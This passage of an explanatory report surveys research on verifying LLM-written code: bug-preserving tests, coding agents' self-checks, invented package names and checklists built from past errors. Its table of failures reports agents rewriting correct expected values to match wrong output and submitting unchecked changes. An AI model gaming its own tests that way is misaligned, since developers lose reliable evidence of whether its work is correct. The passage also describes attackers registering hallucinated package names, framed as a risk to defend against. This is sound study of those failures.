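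The researchers called a test effective if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one, and misguided if it did the reverse. For example, one method should have treated two pieces of text as equal even if they were stored in different types of object. The buggy version returned false, and a model that saw that version wrote a misguided test that expected false.

| Models | Version shown | Effective tests | Misguided tests |
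|---|---|---|---|
| All | Buggy | 2.98% | 3.84% |
| All | Corrected | 8.51% | 0.46% |
| Without reasoning | Buggy | 3.51% | 2.94% |
| With reasoning | Buggy | 2.54% | 4.61% |
| Without reasoning | Corrected | 7.96% | 0.44% |
| With reasoning | Corrected | 8.99% | 0.47% |

Models that saw the buggy version wrote more tests that required the buggy behavior than tests that exposed it. Reasoning models wrote better tests than the others from correct code but worse ones from buggy code. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given buggy code, reasoning lowered its share of effective tests from 3.96% to 2.50% and raised its share of misguided tests from 3.22% to 3.92%. This is likely because a model that understands code better also predicts its output better, including its wrong answers.

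Zhao and colleagues then had models describe what a method was meant to do and write tests from that description, with the method's code removed. This raised the share of effective tests from 2.98% to 4.50%. Adding the description but leaving the code in view raised it only to 3.17%.

Asking the model to look for mistakes in the code before describing it worked even better, with 4.98% of tests effective and 1.91% misguided. These tests exposed bugs in an average of 87 of the 318 methods, up from 45 when the model wrote tests with the buggy code in view. When the model looked for mistakes but wrote its tests with the code still in view, only 3.06% were effective, so looking for mistakes helped mainly when the model then wrote its tests without the code.

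However, a description can preserve the bug. Two people read the descriptions written by two of the models and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's preserved the bug in 15% of cases and gave the correct behaviour in 62%. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the figures were 21% and 47%. These figures may be too optimistic for new software, because the projects are public and the models may have seen the corrected code in training.

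Some testing tools make the problem worse by rewriting or discarding tests that fail, on the assumption that the code is right. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 past changes to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests and revised them until they passed on the faulty code or it ran out of attempts. Depending on the library, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests enforced the fault, and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. A tool that keeps only passing tests would have discarded the tests that revealed the fault.

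In one SciPy example, the planted fault made an ordinary function call raise an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error. Such tests can last a long time. In the project histories that Charoosaei and colleagues followed, 83% to 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still did so at the end.

### How agents' own checks fail

The 249 failed engineering programs in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* show how coding agents' tests of their own work can go wrong. The researchers identified six weaknesses, and one program could have several.

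| Weakness | Share of failed programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Tests checked only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 treated properties such as the symmetry of a matrix as proof that the calculation was right |
| Program and reference calculation shared an error or unchecked assumption | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading in both |
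| Agent adjusted a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changed the program after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a strain calculation and submitted it unchecked |
| Tests were too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was trying to measure |

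In the last example, even a program that always returned zero would have passed. If part of a structure should move by 1 millimetre and a test allows an error of 2 millimetres, an answer of zero also passes. GPT-5.6 Luna's program passed its own tests but failed all six independent checks.

The 28.5% applies only to programs that failed after the agent submitted them. It doesn't measure how often agents' tests share errors with their programs in general, or how many mistakes the agents caught before submitting. The rate also varied between models, from 11 of 68 failed programs for GPT-5.6 Luna to 16 of 37 for Kimi K3. Language models classified the programs. Three agreed completely on 104, and a fourth decided the other 145.

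The tests covered too few cases much more often than they repeated an error in the code. Both problems can have the same cause, though, since a model that overlooks distorted shapes when it writes a program may overlook them again when testing it.

### Giving the tests to someone else

The model that writes the best code may not write the best tests. In a separate part of the engineering study, models wrote programs and tests without running anything. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on programs and 82.6% on tests.

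The researchers then had Astra write programs and Fable test them. Fable could run each program but not read its source code, and Astra could not submit a program without Fable's approval. The estimated chance of succeeding on all three attempts was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote programs alone. With the roles reversed, it was 84.7%. But the pairs could also run and revise their programs, unlike the single models in this comparison, and the researchers did not pair any model with a copy of itself. So having a different model write the tests may explain little of the gain.

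In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services, including a room-booking system, along with tests for them. The researchers planted 46 faults in reference versions of the services and measured how many each set of tests detected. Claude's original tests detected 85.1% on average. Another copy of Claude started from the specification (the written description of what the program should do) and later read the code, and its tests detected 95.4%. Tests by GPT-5.5, a different company's model, detected 85.1%, no better than Claude's original tests.

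Part of the second copy's advantage may come from extra work, since it received faulty variants that its tests had missed and could add tests for them. The result is also weak evidence about shared misunderstandings, because all the programs Claude wrote were correct. Most of the gaps in Claude's own tests involved rules that it had followed in the code but not thought to test. For example, it correctly tied certain records to a user rather than to a single login session, but no test checked this.

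### Where expected results can come from

A test's expected result is independent of the program if the cause of an error in the program would not also make the expected result wrong. Expected results taken from a specification don't depend on the code, but they still depend on how the model reads the specification. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) found that expected results generated from requirements, without the code, agreed more with the requirements than with the program. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that taking expected results from a written specification improved fault detection in model-written code but did not make the tests reliable.

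Worked examples make a specification more useful. Stating that a $50 order is charged for shipping would expose the misreading of "over $50". A tester can also ask about unclear points. In Sion and April's experiment, the step that worked only from the specification raised at least one question in 91.1% of runs. But a model that is confident in its misreading won't ask.

Tests based on a specification can also reject correct programs. Only 0.7% of the tests written by the second copy of Claude wrongly rejected the reference version, most often because they required something the specification left open. But requiring programs to pass every test would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, even after the researchers fixed a fault in their testing software. Someone therefore has to decide whether a failed test has found a bug.

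Known solutions, such as a published value or a result worked out by hand, don't depend on the model's reading of the task, but they usually cover only a few cases. In one engineering task, Fable's first program matched a known solution to within about 0.00000000001 but failed under other loads.

An invariant is a property that every correct answer must have, so a test can check for it without knowing the exact answer. For example, the largest number in a list must be in the list, and the faulty function breaks this rule. In the engineering task, Astra shifted the whole boundary of a structure by the same amount. The inside should have shifted equally but didn't, which led Fable to find an incorrect derivative in its program.

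But many wrong programs satisfy the invariants too. The rule that a larger order should never lose free shipping holds whether the offer starts at $50 or just above it. This is why general consistency checks so often missed errors in the engineering programs.

Earlier versions of a program can supply expected results for behaviour that should stay the same. Among the fault-enforcing tests that Charoosaei and colleagues could compare with the code before the change, 99.8% required new behaviour, so running the tests on the old version would have flagged nearly all of them. But this check would also flag every intended change in behaviour, and it can't reveal a bug that the old version already had.

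Even an independent expected result is of little use if the agent can change it when its program fails. Kimi K3 had the correct stress value and replaced it. When Astra and Fable worked as a pair, only the tester could change the tests, and it reran the accumulated tests on each new version of the program.

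## Checks built from records of past mistakes

Developers can use a record of a model's past mistakes to decide what to test. For example, if many of the functions it wrote to find the largest number in a list failed when every number was negative, they can test each new function of this kind on such a list. This doesn't require the model to know anything about its own habits.

### From failures to checks

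Building and using such a check takes five steps:

1. Collect the model's outputs on many tasks like those it will face.
2. Mark the failures with tests or known answers, not with the model's own opinion.
3. Group the failures into recurring types, such as starting a running maximum from 0.
4. Write a check for each type, in this case a test on a list of negative numbers.
5. Apply the checks to new work.

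Developers can automate much of this. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes questions with checkable answers, gives them to a model and searches further where the model fails. The program groups the failures by comparing descriptions of both the question and the error, because two wrong answers on the same subject can have different causes. Another language model then describes each group's weakness and its limits, using typical failures and borderline failures paired with similar questions that the tested model got right.

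The program found 19 groups of failures for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4 from existing benchmarks, and 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2. But 32% to 51% of the failures, depending on the model, fit no group, so a checklist made from the groups would not cover them. Because the program seeks out failures, its records show what can go wrong but not how often it does in ordinary use. For example, when the search started from a set of basic programming problems, Llama got 90% of the questions wrong.

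### Invented software packages

The clearest case of a recurring mistake that a program can check is package hallucination, in which a model recommends or uses a package that does not exist. A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public index, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Usually the code that relies on the invented package fails to run. But an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code, which anyone who follows the model's suggestion will install.

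Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The models invented 205,474 different package names. On average, commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models at least 21.7%. The first version of the paper puts the overall rate at 19.7%.

The models invented many of these names habitually rather than by chance during sampling. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each one ten more times. According to Socket, a software security company, 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten reruns.

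Newer models do better, but they still invent package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models from 2026 on 199,840 generations and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. That is about the level of commercial models in 2024, though open models no longer do worse than commercial ones. All five models invented the same 104 names, among others. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that larger models invented packages at rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower than smaller models from the same family, but none of the eight models tested avoided the mistake entirely.

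Even for such a simple mistake, the record can contain errors. An earlier version of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* listed 127 package names as invented by all five models, but 26 of them were correct. Python code uses those names for packages that the index lists under different names.

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) may have a similar problem. It reports that six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, invented 22.2% of the packages in their code for the programming language Rust. Nearly half of these were real parts of Rust's standard library that the researchers' program classed as separate packages. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names are real Rust names with a stray "t" in front, such as "trefcell" for RefCell. This suggests the program misread tab characters as the letter "t", so the true rate is probably lower.

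### Asking the model or checking the index

Zheng and colleagues told three open models to check each package name they used and, if they judged any name to be invented, to rewrite the code, up to three times. In a separate condition, the researchers gave the models the five most relevant real packages for each task, plus a fixed list based on the ten standard-library names that models had most often misused.

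*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that decides, in place of the model, which package names the model can write. The program monitors the text as the model writes it and steps in when the model starts to name a package in an installation command. For each possible next token, it checks whether any name in an index of real packages begins with the text that would result. If none does, it sets the token's probability to zero. For example, after writing "google-", the model can't add "protobuf" if no name in the index begins with "google-protobuf". The program lets the name end only when the whole name is in the index.

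| Method | Model | Invented packages before | Invented packages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks its own names | CodeLlama | 26.3% | 25.5% |
| Model checks its own names | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (Rust) | 21.9% | 18.7% |
| Model checks its own names | OpenCoder (Rust) | 19.3% | 17.1% |
| Model checks its own names | Qwen2.5-Coder (Rust) | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Suggested packages and list of misused names | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (Rust) | 21.9% | 20.0% |
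| Suggested packages and list of misused names | OpenCoder (Rust) | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Suggested packages and list of misused names | Qwen2.5-Coder (Rust) | 20.1% | 20.4% |
| Index check during generation | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 11.6% | 0% |

The starting rates differ because the experiments used different models, prompts and languages. Self-checks removed 3% to 15% of the invented names, while PackMonitor removed all of them and added at most 0.3 seconds per response. The models that checked themselves were all open and mostly small, so a leading model might do better.

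PackMonitor guarantees that a package is in the index, but the package may still be unsafe or unsuited to the task. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) used a classifier to flag suspicious packages among those that locally run coding models recommended. About half of the 179 flagged names existed on PyPI, many as lookalikes of well-known packages, so they would have passed an index check.

A developer can also use the record to change the model itself. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected the real and invented packages that three models recommended. They then trained small additions to each model to make its invented names less likely. The rate of invented packages fell by 79.9% on the prompts used for training and by 65.4% on new prompts of the same kind. When the models wrote code instead of recommending packages,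 the rate fell by only 12.8%. So a correction based on mistakes in one kind of request may not help much with another.

PackMonitor works so well because the index is a nearly complete list of right answers. Developers learned from the record of mistakes what kind of error to look for, but the check itself doesn't use the record. A list of previously invented names would be a much worse check because it would miss any new ones. Most mistakes in code can't be checked against a list of right answers, so checks for them have to rely on descriptions of past mistakes.

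### Planning errors from past attempts

In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned an agent's past failures into descriptions of its mistakes and used them to review its plans before it acted. They ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 three times on each of 100 research questions and kept the 32 questions that it answered correctly in some runs but not in others. Comparing a success with a failure on the same question helps show which decision led to the different result.

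One question asked which character an actor from the film *Sleepy Hollow* played in the last six Harry Potter films. In one attempt, the agent chose Richard Griffiths, who appeared in *Sleepy Hollow* but in only some of the six. In the successful attempts, it checked all the conditions and found Michael Gambon.

Gemini 3 Pro compared the attempts and wrote 68 diagnoses, which it merged into four types of error. The researchers dropped one as too narrow. The remaining three were failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, continuing to use a tool that doesn't work, and relying on search summaries without reading the pages.

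When the agent writes a plan for a new task, a copy of the same model in a separate conversation compares the plan with these three types. If the copy finds a serious error, it rewrites the plan using examples of past failures and successes. The agent can also ask for a new plan partway through the task, and the copy reviews that plan too.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the 165 tasks in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark that involves searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They compared it with Self-Refine and with Reflexion, in which an agent writes notes about its failed attempts.

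| Agent | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Reflexion | 49.7% | 52.7% |
| Self-Refine | 49.7% | 50.9% |
| PreFlect without the distilled errors | 50.3% | Not tested |
| PreFlect without new plans partway through | 51.5% | Not tested |
| Full PreFlect | 58.2% | 59.4% |

Without the list of distilled errors, PreFlect did little better than the older methods. Adding the list raised GPT-4.1's score by 7.9 percentage points, or 13 tasks. This is good evidence that the list helped, though 13 tasks is a small number, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

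The experiment doesn't show that the list had to come from a record. A careful person could have written "check every condition in the question" without seeing any of the agent's attempts, and the version without the distilled errors had no list at all. The record also didn't have to be the model's own, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.1 points using the list made from GPT-4.1's attempts. GPT-4.1 gained 12.1 points, which could reflect a better fit with its own record, but it also started from a lower score.

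### Rules from a company's code reviews

In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) studied records of a different kind of mistake, a model's failure to notice problems. At GA technologies, a Japanese property technology company, developers can have a system called Kleene review their code changes before a colleague does. Kleene runs inside the developer's coding agent, and part of it uses rules based on human reviewers' past comments.

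To decide which comments should become rules, the company gave a model the old code without the human comment and let it review the code up to three times. If the model never made the same point, as happened in 627 of 974 recorded tests, the comment could become a rule. Many of the rules concern the company's own conventions, which a model has no way of learning, so a miss doesn't always indicate weak reasoning.

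Over 65 days, 464 rules had at least one chance to apply. Kleene cited 259 of them as the reason for a comment, but only 94 led to a comment followed by a recorded change to the code. These changes don't prove the rules were necessary, because Kleene might have made the same comments without them.

A small experiment tested this more directly. The researchers wrote 20 code changes to test five rules. Half the changes had a problem the reviewer should report, and in the other half a similar request would be wrong. Claude Opus 5 reviewed each change with no added information, with the original human comments, or with the rule.

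| Information given | Problems reported | Unwanted requests where the rule did not apply | Unwanted requests where an exception applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Original human comments | 8 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Extracted rule | 10 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Both the comments and the rules helped the reviewer find more problems. When a one-sentence comment asked only for the word "opportunity" to be spelled out, for example, the reviewer objected to other abbreviated names. The rules did slightly better than the original comments, but the difference could be chance. The rules may have helped with exceptions, because a rule states when not to object and a comment on a single change usually doesn't. But the researchers knew the rules when they wrote the test cases, which could favour the rules.

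### Whether models need different checklists

Giving each model its own checklist makes the most sense if models fail in different ways. In *CLI-Universe*, Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested several agents on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. GPT-5.4 then read every failed attempt and picked the main reason it failed. For each of the four leading models, poor checking of the finished work was the most common kind of cause, accounting for 47% to 60% of failures.

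The models' checking failed in different ways, though. A check too shallow to catch the problem was the main cause of 36% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and 10% of GPT-5.3-Codex's. GPT-5.3-Codex had not checked at all, or had checked the wrong thing, in 47% of its failures, compared with 20% for Claude. A smaller model that Hua and colleagues trained failed mostly for other reasons, such as repeating the same step.

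This suggests different instructions for each model. A developer might require GPT-5.3-Codex to run a test before it finishes, and require Claude to show that its test would fail on a broken version of the program. But a single list could include both instructions, and neither would harm the other model's work much. The percentages are shares of each model's failures, so they don't show how often either model skips a check in general, and they depend on the judgment of one language model.

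Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the value of a separate list for each model depends on how specific the entries are. More than half of the standard-library names that models treated as packages came from at least two of the six models. Of the other invented names, 74.6% came from only one model. A list of exact names would therefore have to be written for each model, while an instruction to check that every package exists would suit them all and also cover names that no model has invented yet.

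### The comparison that would settle it

Researchers could test whether a model gains more from its own record by having it check its new answers under four conditions: no list, a generic list, a list based on another model's mistakes, and a list based on its own. The lists should be equally long, and researchers should count both the wrong answers it approves and the right answers it rejects.

They would also need to swap the records between models, because one record may simply be better than another. Suppose that in 100 wrong answers, model A catches 30 more with its own record and 26 more with model B's. That looks like a benefit of 4 from using its own record. But suppose model B catches 18 more with its own record and 20 more with A's. Then A's record helps both models more. The advantage of a model's own record is:

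own-record advantage = ½ × [(A with A's record + B with B's record) − (A with B's record + B with A's record)]

In this example, it is ½ × [(30 + 18) − (26 + 20)], or only 1 extra error caught.

No published study appears to have run this comparison on models that check their own work. Wang and colleagues gave two models the same record. Asada and colleagues did not compare their rules with a set chosen in another way. The closest experiment is Blandfort and Pawar's, but its task was to forecast behaviour, not to find errors. Models did no better with their own records than with other models' records, and an outside analyst made better use of the records than the models did.

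Those results give reason to doubt that a model has any special ability to use its own record, but the record's content could still help. For example, a test with negative numbers is most useful for checking a model that often mishandles them, whether that model, another model or an ordinary program runs the test.

### False alarms and outdated records

A longer checklist catches more errors, but it also raises more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of correct functions and the checks err independently, the share of correct functions with at least one false alarm is:

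share wrongly flagged = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of checks. With three checks the share is 14%, and with ten it is 40%. This is the best argument for a model-specific list, because a developer who knows which mistakes a model rarely makes can leave those checks out.

Checks that rely on a model's judgment are the most likely to raise false alarms. PreFlect was instructed to flag only errors that would make the task fail, yet it flagged 74% of GPT-4.1's plans on GAIA. The agent had solved 46% of the tasks without any review, so some of the flagged plans would probably have worked. Nearly all the flags concerned unchecked conditions or poor choices of tool. When it flags this many plans, the list acts more like a general reminder to check conditions and choose tools carefully than a way to detect bad plans. This does little harm when a plan is easy to rewrite, but rewriting working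 code can break it.

Kleene has a filter for unhelpful comments. Before it reports a problem, it must judge whether the problem could cause a fault or future work, whether it affects other people, and whether the reasons would persuade the developer. It withdrew 906 of its 1,799 comments that cited a rule. Even so, when Asada and colleagues read 79 further comments citing 12 of the rules, 45 requested no change, including 27 that stated that the rule applied. How often a reviewer cites a rule is therefore a poor measure of the rule's value.

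A check that runs the code has an advantage here, because a correct function for finding the largest number will always pass the test on negative numbers. MirageCheck's verdict also depended on a specific observation, but a model had to make that observation.

Records also go out of date when developers update a model. Huang and colleagues compared failures across several generations of GPT and Mistral models. Some weaknesses persisted across versions, while others in newer models were confined to specialised topics, such as a fine detail of atomic physics. An old checklist may therefore include some checks that are still useful and others for mistakes the model no longer makes, and it may miss new mistakes. Training a model on its own mistakes also makes the record out of date, because the record describes the model before that training.

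How often a reviewer uses a check is a weak basis for deciding whether to retire it. Kleene never cited 205 of the 464 rules, but its logs don't show whether the relevant situation never arose or Kleene failed to open the rule. Keeping the most promising half of the rules, judged by features such as length and examples, would have kept 53.8% of those that later produced a comment for a developer, barely more than the 49.2% expected from a random choice.

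A developer could more directly repeat the test that selected the rules. After an update, they could give the new model the old code without one of the rules, and drop that rule if the model now finds the problem by itself. This would remove checks the model no longer needs, but the developer would still have to collect and mark a fresh set of outputs to find its new mistakes.
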